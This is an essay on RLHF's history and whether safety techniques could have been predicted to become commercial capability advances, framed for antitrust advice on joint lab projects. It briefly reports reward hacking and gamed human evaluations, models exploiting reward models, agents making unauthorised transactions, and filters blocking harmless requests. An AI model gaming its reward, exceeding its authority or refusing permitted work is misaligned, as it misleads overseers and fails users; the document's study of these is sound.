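# Could Anyone Have Predicted Which AI Safety Techniques Would Become Capability Advances?

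## The techniques, the four predictions and why rival labs' lawyers care

AI safety research looks for ways to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing harm. Several of its methods have become ordinary parts of commercial products. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce the kind of output that people have judged to be good. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard version. They describe RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have) and a practical tool for preparing a model for release. By 2023 it was a key part of training OpenAI's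 GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

Those four companies compete with one another, but they also have reasons to cooperate on safety, since an accident at one could hurt the public and the other three. Before rivals set up a joint safety project, somebody has to judge whether it will remain a safety project or end up improving what all of them sell, as RLHF did. Whether a well-informed researcher or lawyer could have judged RLHF correctly before the products existed depends on how the technique works and what counts as having predicted it.

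### From raw text to a customer reply

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer its mail, and a customer writes, "My kettle arrived cracked and I have guests on Friday. What do I do?"

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text used for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model fresh from pre-training has learned a great deal about kettles, refunds and letters of complaint, but it only continues text. It might follow the customer's message with a second complaint from a different customer, or with the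 rest of a forum thread, because those often follow such a message on the web. It could also write a good reply, but nothing yet makes that likely.

Supervised fine-tuning is the next stage. People write or select example answers, such as "Sorry about that. Send us a photo of the crack and we will post a new one by express today." The developer then trains the model further on many pairs of messages and answers, using the same next-word method as before, and the model starts to write like the shop's staff. But somebody has to write each example, and good examples don't show which of two decent replies is better.

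The human-feedback stage supplies that. The model drafts two replies to the kettle message. Draft A apologises, asks for a photo and offers an express replacement, while draft B recites the returns policy for three paragraphs. A paid worker picks A. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people will prefer. The reward model can then score any reply, including ones no worker has read. Nobody has to write a formula for a good reply, and as Casper and colleagues point out, people often find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one.

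In the next step, reinforcement learning, the first model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In practice, they repeat the process several times, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's replies.

A reward model predicts approval, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. For example, draft C might read "Your new kettle will arrive on Thursday" when no one has checked the stock. A worker who cannot see the warehouse may well prefer C to A, and if enough workers do, training will push the model towards confident promises. RLHF can therefore make a product more pleasing without making it safer. Casper and colleagues list among the "fundamental" limits of RLHF the problem that people can be misled and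 so their evaluations can be gamed. By "fundamental" they mean that fully solving the problem would require some other method.

Two newer techniques change who makes the judgements or what is judged. AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judgements with those of an AI model, often guided by written principles. Given the principle "never promise what the shop has not confirmed", a judging model should choose A over C. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. If the kettle customer wants a partial refund, the model has to combine a price, a discount and a postage charge. Outcome supervision would give full reward to an answer in which two mistakes cancel out, but process supervision would not. Most early work on process supervision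 used mathematics problems, where a person can check each line.

### What the leading models of late 2026 use

Today's leading models are still trained in the stages above, though the companies publish few details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with that model in September, describes pre-training followed by "post-training", the industry's term for all later training. Post-training aimed to make the assistant's behaviour fit a written statement of values called Claude's constitution. Workers whom Anthropic reaches through outside platforms help by choosing between outputs ("preference selection"), as in the kettle example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor on November 9, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards at length, found nothing meaningfully new in its account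 of training (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

OpenAI instead emphasizes reinforcement learning that gets the model to reason at length before it answers, according to the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which does not specify whether human comparisons supply any of the reward. The card also describes using a large and varied set of examples to teach the model to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Some of the training data comes from experienced professionals engaged to represent real office work, and some comes from OpenAI's earlier models, which may write examples for both instruction following and safety. OpenAI's *Safety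 overview* (2026) describes alignment improvements throughout training, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so alignment work is no longer a separate stage whose cost could be isolated.

Labs therefore now use human preferences and written principles, and reinforcement learning is widespread. Outsiders cannot say how much of a model's quality each accounts for. In *Behold Mythos!* (2026), the education company DeepLearning.AI listed training data and methods among the things Anthropic had not disclosed about Claude Fable 5.

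### Where safety ends and capability begins

A safety technique here is a method whose developers justified it mainly as a way to make AI systems do what people intend or avoid harm. The definition uses the stated justification because the effects may take years to appear, and a lawyer looking at a proposed project has only the justification to go on. A capability advance is a change that makes AI systems able to do more, or more useful to paying customers. Systems that can do more are usually more useful to customers, but not always. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback was negative, and many customers liked the model less than its predecessors even though it could do more.

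A dual-use technique serves both a protective purpose and another one, here usually safety and commercial capability. AI companies mostly use the term differently. Anthropic, for example, applies it to subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. A capability externality is a capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect. The term is borrowed from economics, where an externality is a deal's effect on people outside it.

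The alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Anthropic accepts that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity requests, because it wanted a wide margin of safety. OpenAI monitors every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The tax is negative when the safer model also performs better. OpenAI reports a result like this for GPT-6 Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer legitimate ones.

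Instruction following best shows why nobody can cleanly separate safety from capability. Suppose a shop lets a model issue refunds but tells it to ask a person before paying out more than £50. A model that respects the limit is safer than one that ignores it, and it is also the only one the shop would pay for. OpenAI ran a similar test in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI also gave the models a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%, so clearer instructions removed much of the older model's problem. A safety researcher would see these figures as a measure of harm avoided, while a business would use them to judge whether it can let the model handle money unsupervised. OpenAI's launch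 page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says customers can "delegate tasks with greater confidence" and supports this with a safety test in which the older model, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the new one never did.

Definitions do not cleanly separate safety work from capabilities work. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post that urges researchers to work on both at once, defines capabilities work as enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems, and alignment work as ensuring that they are "safe, reliable, and aligned with human values". That definition counts reliability as alignment, yet reliability is also a large part of what customers buy. The overlap is only partial, though. A faster chip is a capability advance that nobody would justify as safety work, and a safety filter that blocks some harmless questions along with the dangerous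 ones makes the product a little worse.

### Four predictions

"Could anyone have predicted it?" runs together four questions of very different difficulty.

The easiest prediction is whether a technique would improve products at all. Anyone who believed in 2017 that customers like machines that follow instructions could have answered yes for RLHF, but they could also have answered yes for many other techniques. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* covers fourteen areas where the two kinds of research overlap, including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), protection against poisoned training data, and the supervision of models that outperform their supervisors. A forecaster who says yes to everything on such a list may usually be right, but that doesn't help a lawyer who has to tell one project from another.

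Predicting which technique would become a capability advance is harder, because it requires ranking the candidates. In 2018 OpenAI researchers were also proposing debate, in which two models argue and a person decides who is right. To have predicted RLHF in this sense, a forecaster must have ranked it above debate and the other candidates of the time, and expected less of the ones that never got beyond research.

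A forecast of how much a technique will improve a model needs a unit, such as the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model or the number of paying users. It also needs a baseline. For RLHF, the right baseline is a model of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning, because training on example answers already does much to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Someone could correctly predict that human feedback would improve a model's replies and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how much the improvement would be worth.

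The remaining prediction is when the gain would arrive, or through whom. A method can be published years before anyone builds a product on it, and the company that profits may not be the one that wrote the paper. Counterfactual availability matters here, meaning whether, and how soon, others would have developed the technique if its actual developers had not. So does know-how, the practical skill, code, data and staff experience that a published paper does not convey. If a paper is enough, a joint project gives its members little they could not have learned by reading it. If the know-how is scarce, sharing it may be the most valuable thing the project does, and companies guard that kind of help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, notes that the company's terms already forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, and describes new filters that detect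 requests for help with building the most advanced language models. Anthropic gives a safety reason for the filters: it does not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Elsewhere in the document it calls them "competitive use safeguards".

The following sections score each of the four predictions separately, since a forecaster can get one right and the next wrong. The scores have to be based on what people knew when they made the decision, whereas most of the familiar commentary on RLHF comes from people who already knew how things had turned out. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known, makes it easier to believe anyone who now says the outcome was obvious.

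### Why lawyers have to ask

Antitrust law aims to keep rivals competing, but it lets them do some research together. US courts generally judge such projects under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits instead of condemning it outright. A joint project to test whether models give away instructions for making a weapon hardly affects the labs' prices or the quality of their products. A joint project on human feedback could affect competition much more if it makes every member's assistant markedly better. Customers could get a better product sooner, but companies that would have raced each other to that improvement could now get it together, each knowing that the others will be no further ahead, while a smaller rival outside the project goes without. Both projects might have "safety" in their title. The lawyers have to advise when the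 companies sign, with only a forecast of what the research will produce, but a regulator or court may examine the agreement years later, when the product is on sale and its value is clear.

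## Earlier literature: learning from preferences before it was called alignment

Published research is a good place to look for forecasts made without hindsight, because it is dated. Casper and colleagues trace learning from human feedback to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that you can learn what people want by watching what they choose. Computer scientists were applying versions of the method to robots and games years before Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, and most of them were trying to save programmers work or money. If their research would have led to RLHF anyway, the safety researchers only made it happen sooner, and a company outside a joint safety project would still have gotten the technique, but later.

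### Teaching robots by comparison

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. There is no reward model, so somebody has to write the formula that calculates the reward. This is easy for Tetris but hard for a robot that hands a bottle to someone walking past, so some researchers asked people for judgements instead.

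*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a system in which a person watches a program play and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER fits a model to the key presses, uses it to predict how much the trainer would like each possible move, and makes the move with the highest prediction. The fitted model is in effect a reward model, although TAMER aims only at immediate approval and relies on the trainer to consider long-term consequences. Nine people trained it on Tetris and nineteen on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris programs were clearing about 66 lines, faster progress than Knox and Stone could find for any earlier method. Some methods that learned without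 a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

Knox and Stone wanted to reduce the number of costly trials and let people without technical training teach machines. Their argument was mainly about cost, though they also remarked that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked the human for less, only a ranking. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the program learns a scoring function from the ranking. The program then uses that function to screen its own new behaviours and shows the expert the most promising one. Apart from the subject matter, this is the loop later used to train chatbots. The method was meant for swarm robotics, where simulators are slow and inaccurate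 because cheap robots differ from one another. In a maze test, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 without the learned scoring function. In place of a human expert, the test used a rule that ranked a robot higher if it got closer to the goal or reached it earlier.

A German group objected to numerical rewards on different grounds. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) and *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) argued that the numbers are often arbitrary, citing an earlier simulation of cancer treatment whose designers had given a patient's death a reward of −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the number with comparisons. A treatment that the patient survives is preferred to one that the patient does not, and the program compares tumour size and side effects separately,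 so two treatments may be incomparable. They also showed that a method based on comparisons can use more of the sampled data. On a pole-balancing task with nine possible actions, a standard method that learns only where one action is clearly best could use 27% of the situations it sampled, while the preference version could use 78%. In these experiments, too, the preferences came from simulated runs and not from people.

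Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, came closest to the later recipe in what they showed the judge: two short clips of behaviour that start from the same situation, with the question of which one looks more like what the judge wants. They also allowed for mistakes. If *f* measures how much better clip A matches the desired behaviour than clip B, their model makes the probability that the judge picks A

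P(A preferred) = Φ(*f* / σ),

where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution and σ is how erratic the judge is. When the clips are equally good, *f* is zero and the judge picks A half the time. As A pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards one. Reward models for chatbots usually rest on almost the same formula with a slightly different S-shaped curve. Wilson and colleagues also had the program choose its own questions, concentrating on cases where its candidate policies disagreed. Their judge was, once more, a program.

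*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this work just as the 2017 paper appeared, and included it. The survey found that, outside a few robotics and board-game projects, nearly all the work used toy problems, where researchers derived the "preferences" from a score they already had. One exception was a real robot arm that learned to hand over a bottle. The survey also shows that the field already had some contact with AI safety. The first difficulty it lists is reward hacking, in which a program collects the reward without doing the job, an idea it takes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and others, 2016). Wirth and colleagues had a more practical hope of making reinforcement learning usable by non-experts.

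### Translation, summaries and chat

Robots and games are quite different from customer-service replies, but language researchers were also working on human feedback. They had a clearer commercial motive, since translators are expensive and collecting ratings from users costs almost nothing.

Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained a translation system on ratings of its own output. They had no human raters, so they scored each output against a human translation and then distorted the scores to imitate people, who give coarse scores, disagree with one another and can be too harsh or too generous. The system improved despite these distortions. The paper came out within weeks of Christiano and colleagues' paper, so the work was almost certainly independent.

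The following year, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler used feedback from real people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They compared five-point ratings with pairwise preferences, found ratings somewhat easier to learn from, and trained a reward model on ratings of only 800 translations. Reinforcement learning against that model raised the system's score by more than one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, which is a useful but modest gain. Researchers in the two traditions knew of each other; Wirth and colleagues thank Riezler in their acknowledgements.

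Kreutzer also worked with the online marketplace eBay on *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018). The paper is probably the best evidence that a company with no interest in AI alignment would try human feedback on its own product. Shoppers' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, but their behaviour when searching in another language was informative enough to help. A manager reading the paper in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that free ratings from customers were of little use. The 800 ratings that did work came from people recruited for the purpose, and somebody had to organise and check them.

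*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Florian Böhm, Yang Gao and colleagues, 2019) came closer still. Summarisation systems of the time trained on ROUGE, a count of the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and people often disliked the summaries that scored best. Böhm and colleagues learned a reward model from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and trained a system against it, and people rated its summaries above those of systems trained on ROUGE. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Natasha Jaques and colleagues, 2019) did something similar for chatbots, using signals from recorded conversations, such as how positive the user's words were and how long the user kept talking. Jaques and colleagues started from a pre-trained model and penalised the chatbot for drifting too far from it, a safeguard that developers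 of RLHF also adopted.

The 2018 and 2019 papers could have drawn on Christiano and colleagues, so they are not evidence of what would have happened without safety researchers. They do show that the method appealed to people whose stated aim was a better translation or summary.

### What was still missing in 2017

Reinforcement learning from preferences had existed for several years by 2017 without producing anything a company would sell. Most of the reasons appear in the survey.

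The reward models were too simple. Most were linear, meaning that a researcher chose a list of measurable features of a behaviour, and the model learned a weight for each and added up the weighted features. Wirth and colleagues describe a chess program that used this approach, with 15 features its designers had picked, and came close to the performance of a good hand-written evaluation function. Nobody can write such a list for a reply to a customer with a cracked kettle. Very few of the surveyed methods could learn anything more complicated than a weighted sum, and those that could needed a lot of computation on large problems. Christiano and colleagues avoided this limitation by using deep neural networks, which find their own features, but Wirth and colleagues noted that this method needed a lot of preferences.

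The next problem was how many preferences people would have to supply. Typical methods needed between 5 and 40 comparisons on toy problems, and Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred on harder ones. The best chess results took 2.12 million, which was feasible only because chess players had already annotated large databases of games. Wirth and colleagues warned that human labour "is usually quite expensive", and a reader in 2017 could not have known whether a good conversational assistant would need a thousand judgements or a hundred million.

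The third gap, the lack of a model worth training, received little attention in the survey, which is mostly about robots and games. People can choose between two replies only if at least one is passable, and language models in 2017 rarely produced one. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), OpenAI built a language-model prototype in mid-2017 using LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Large pre-trained models changed this within about two years, and they also helped with the reward model. Böhm and colleagues built theirs on BERT, a model Google had released in 2018. Instead of a hand-made list of features, they used what BERT had learned about language in pre-training, before it saw any ratings.

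### The idea and the money

By 2012, anyone who followed the robotics and machine-learning conferences could have known that a program can learn a scoring function from comparisons and then train against it. By 2019, anyone in language research could have known that this worked on text. The literature therefore supports a confident prediction that human feedback would improve products, at least for translation and summaries.

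The earlier literature is a poor guide to which technique would matter most. A reading list compiled today consists of forerunners of RLHF because RLHF succeeded, but techniques that never caught on have forerunners too. The 2017 survey is fairer evidence, since it was written before anyone knew the result. In it, the field's most pressing need is a better way of choosing which comparisons to ask for. Its other priorities include methods that avoid rare disasters and methods that handle conflicting goals. It mentions language only briefly, citing one group that had learned from ratings of dialogue. Someone following the survey's priorities would have worked on choosing comparisons, when the method mostly needed larger models and money to pay raters.

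The papers give almost no evidence of how much these methods would matter or when. A gain of one BLEU point cannot be converted into a number of paying customers. After researchers publish a result, it might be two years or twenty before a company expects to earn back the cost of thousands of careful judgements and pays for them. The dispute about whether safety researchers made a difference depends largely on the length of that delay.

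Christiano, who has an obvious interest in the answer, says RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". In his view, the OpenAI team did it before it mattered commercially, and others would have done it once it did. He adds that ChatGPT came from a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3's success and would have done this "or something else equally good". The earlier literature fits this account well. Nguyen, Kreutzer and Böhm were all working toward similar methods, but they lacked large pre-trained models, which were developed for reasons unrelated to human feedback.

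Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano posted the argument, replied that nobody should treat the outcome as inevitable. Habryka wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which should not count because many of its staff came from OpenAI. (The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens Habryka's argument.) Habryka also argued that Schulman was motivated partly by safety. Christiano's own recollection gives some support to the view that the outcome was not inevitable. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. If so, most of the people who could have scaled up the methods in the existing literature didn't believe in them.

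Habryka did name evidence that would count against the safety researchers' importance: RLHF teams at organisations that did not descend from Christiano's.

### LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow

Three systems from 2022 come close to providing that evidence. In January, Google described LaMDA, a conversational model with up to 137 billion parameters. It paid people to judge LaMDA's replies for sense, interest, safety and factual support, and used the judgements to train the model to score candidate replies. LaMDA wrote several replies, discarded those that scored badly on safety, and sent the best of the rest. This setup has a large pre-trained model, human judgements and a learned scorer, so it lacks only the last step of RLHF, the reinforcement learning.

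LaMDA can support either reading. Google had got most of the way independently, which suggests that the remaining step was not far off. But it had also found a method that worked tolerably well without that step. Christiano thinks the most likely world without RLHF is one where "other hackier alternatives work just as well", and LaMDA's filter-and-rank method is a fair example, though it is clumsier because the system has to generate several replies for each one it sends.

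DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned but which ran its own research, did use the full method. It used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train GopherCite, a model from March 2022 that answered factual questions with supporting quotations. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of questions to be high quality, and 67% on a harder set. Sparrow, a general conversational assistant, followed in September. DeepMind trained it on people's preferences and on their judgements of whether it had broken any of 23 rules. People who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. So Habryka's claim was wrong as it stood, because at least one more major lab had a working pipeline by late 2022.

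DeepMind does not pass Habryka's test, however, because the people who took up RLHF there were much like those at OpenAI and had the same reasons. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to fine-tune language models in 2018, later moved to DeepMind and co-wrote the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, already worked at DeepMind when they wrote it. DeepMind also presented Sparrow as research into making dialogue systems safer, and had not released it to the public when ChatGPT appeared.

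That leaves no clear case of a commercial lab that adopted the whole method independently before ChatGPT. But the sample is small, because perhaps a dozen organisations in the world could train a large enough model in 2022. "Almost no other lab" therefore means a handful of labs that chose otherwise. Google launched Bard, which it trained with RLHF, in 2023, within months of ChatGPT. It evidently had the skills, and began to use them once a competitor had shown that customers wanted the result.

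A reasonable guess is that safety-motivated work brought RLHF forward by roughly one to three years. OpenAI published its first strong results on summaries in 2020, and Google reached a near-equivalent with LaMDA in early 2022. The estimate could easily be too low, because Google's engineers could read OpenAI's papers, and we don't know how long they would have taken without them.

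## Experiments on human feedback, 2017 to 2022

How long other companies would have waited depends partly on how convincing the published results were. Between June 2017 and April 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published six papers on the subject. A manager deciding whether to pay for human ratings could have read them as they came out. The second paper would have discouraged many managers, but the later ones come much closer to something a customer would buy.

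### A backflip in under an hour (2017)

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula, such as scrambling an egg. They tested the idea on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games, which had scoring formulas that the program never saw. A hired rater watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The program was then trained to score well on a reward model built from these choices.

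With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the real score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the program beat ordinary reinforcement learning because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. The method also worked on a task that had no score. The researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

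The reward model gives each clip (or, in later work, each reply) a score *r*. As in Wilson and colleagues' formula, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to draft A of the kettle reply, which offers an express replacement, and 0.4 to draft B, which recites the returns policy. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. A few choices of B will pull the two scores closer together. Christiano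 and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 69% to 67%.

For a business, the most useful part of the paper is a footnote that puts the cost of training on one Atari game at about $25 for computing and about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. Human judgement was no longer hopelessly expensive compared with computing. But the backflip the paper demonstrated had no commercial value, and each human-feedback result came from a single training run. A careful reader in 2017 could have concluded that the method was affordable wherever people can spot a good result quickly, but could have said almost nothing about which products that covered.

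The game experiments led to no commercial products, although a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), improved the method by adding expert demonstrations. The formula remained in use much longer. Direct preference optimisation, which other researchers proposed in 2023, builds it into the language model's training, so the developer needs no separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes this method and a later one in which people judge only whether a single output is desirable.

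### Happy endings and "smart copiers" (2019)

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In the easier tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction in a happy or vividly descriptive way, and raters picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using four times as many choices made no difference. Raters also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained with an automatic detector of positive Amazon reviews 77% of the time.

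Ziegler and colleagues had to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Without a safeguard, it produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily!", which the reward model apparently rated as very happy. So they trained against an adjusted reward:

*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the text the model receives and *y* is its output. The starting model would write *y* with probability ρ(*y*|*x*), and the model in training writes it with probability π(*y*|*x*). The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1, the value the paper used for news summaries. If a reply scores 1.2 and training has made it twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, and the adjusted reward is 0.90. A reply that scores only 1.0 but has become just twice as likely has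 an adjusted reward of 0.93, so it now ranks higher.

Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible result of training under the penalty, which is each output's original probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 between the two kettle drafts would multiply the odds of A over B by exp(8), or nearly 3,000. But an output with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero. Human feedback mostly brings out what the model learned in pre-training, so people could have expected it to become more useful as pre-trained models improved. Few people drew that conclusion in 2019, when those models had learned much less.

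The harder task was to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, with 60,000 human choices for each model. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The models were mostly "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary by 60% to 40% on news and 55% to 45% on Reddit. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. In a small check, 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on written examples.

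In one training run, a programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible ratings while staying fluent. Raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

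A product manager reading these results in September 2019 would probably not have adopted the method. After 60,000 human judgements, the summariser did worse than a method that takes a minute to program. The style results were more promising, since 5,000 judgements were enough to control tone reliably. Ziegler and colleagues were more optimistic and called this line of work "important both from a capability and safety perspective". They also argued that it would matter particularly for dialogue, because nobody can define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it. They had correctly predicted in print, three years before ChatGPT, that the method would be useful and roughly where.

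### Beating a model ten times the size (2020)

The fix was mostly to change how labels were collected. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected ratings in large batches instead of continuously during training, which made poor work easier to catch. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% for researchers with each other.

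"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on written examples. The larger human-feedback model did better still and, without further training, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on them.

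The human-feedback models wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to like, and this accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. With length held constant, raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. When models were trained harder against an early version of the reward model, their summaries improved for a while and then got worse, even though the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, people liked the higher-scoring summaries less than the lower-scoring ones.

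In September 2020, a careful reader of "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" could have concluded that human feedback works on real text and can substitute for using a much larger model, which would cost more to run. The method was still discouragingly expensive. It took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the larger of the two feedback models took about 320 days of work for a single graphics processor. The expense ruled out the most informative comparison, which would have spent the same labelling effort on high-quality written examples. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" did say that the method should work wherever people can compare outputs, including dialogue, translation and question answering, and warned that it might contribute to job losses. A reader could have seen from this that the technique was not confined to safety.

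### Prompts against preferences (2021)

Human feedback might have turned out to be unnecessary. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple alternative. The researchers placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before whatever the user typed. In each one, the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The method used no reinforcement learning, and people made about 6,000 comparisons only to evaluate the results. The prompt made Anthropic's larger models more truthful and less toxic. Testers preferred larger prompted models to smaller ones, up to 13 billion parameters. They could hardly tell the 13-billion-parameter model from one with 52 billion, which the researchers attributed to the testers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

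On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the small models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. The alignment tax had become a benefit in the larger models, months before anyone reported the same pattern for human feedback. Another result helps in choosing which technique to back. Askell and colleagues compared reward-style models, which learn to tell better from worse, with models that only imitate good examples. Learning from comparisons was clearly better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but gave little benefit where an answer simply passes or fails, as with whether code runs correctly.

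A reader in December 2021 could have taken this as a warning about baselines. If a few pages of invented dialogue can turn a raw model into a decent assistant, some of the improvement credited to human feedback comes from abilities the raw model already had. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to that dialogue today is its constitution, which is used in training instead of being placed before every conversation.

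The paper also defines an aligned assistant as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", which makes product quality part of the safety goal.

### InstructGPT and the 1.6% (March 2022)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was already selling access to, to produce InstructGPT. Most of the training requests came from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used some 13,000 requests. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 requests, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per request. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 requests and no further labels.

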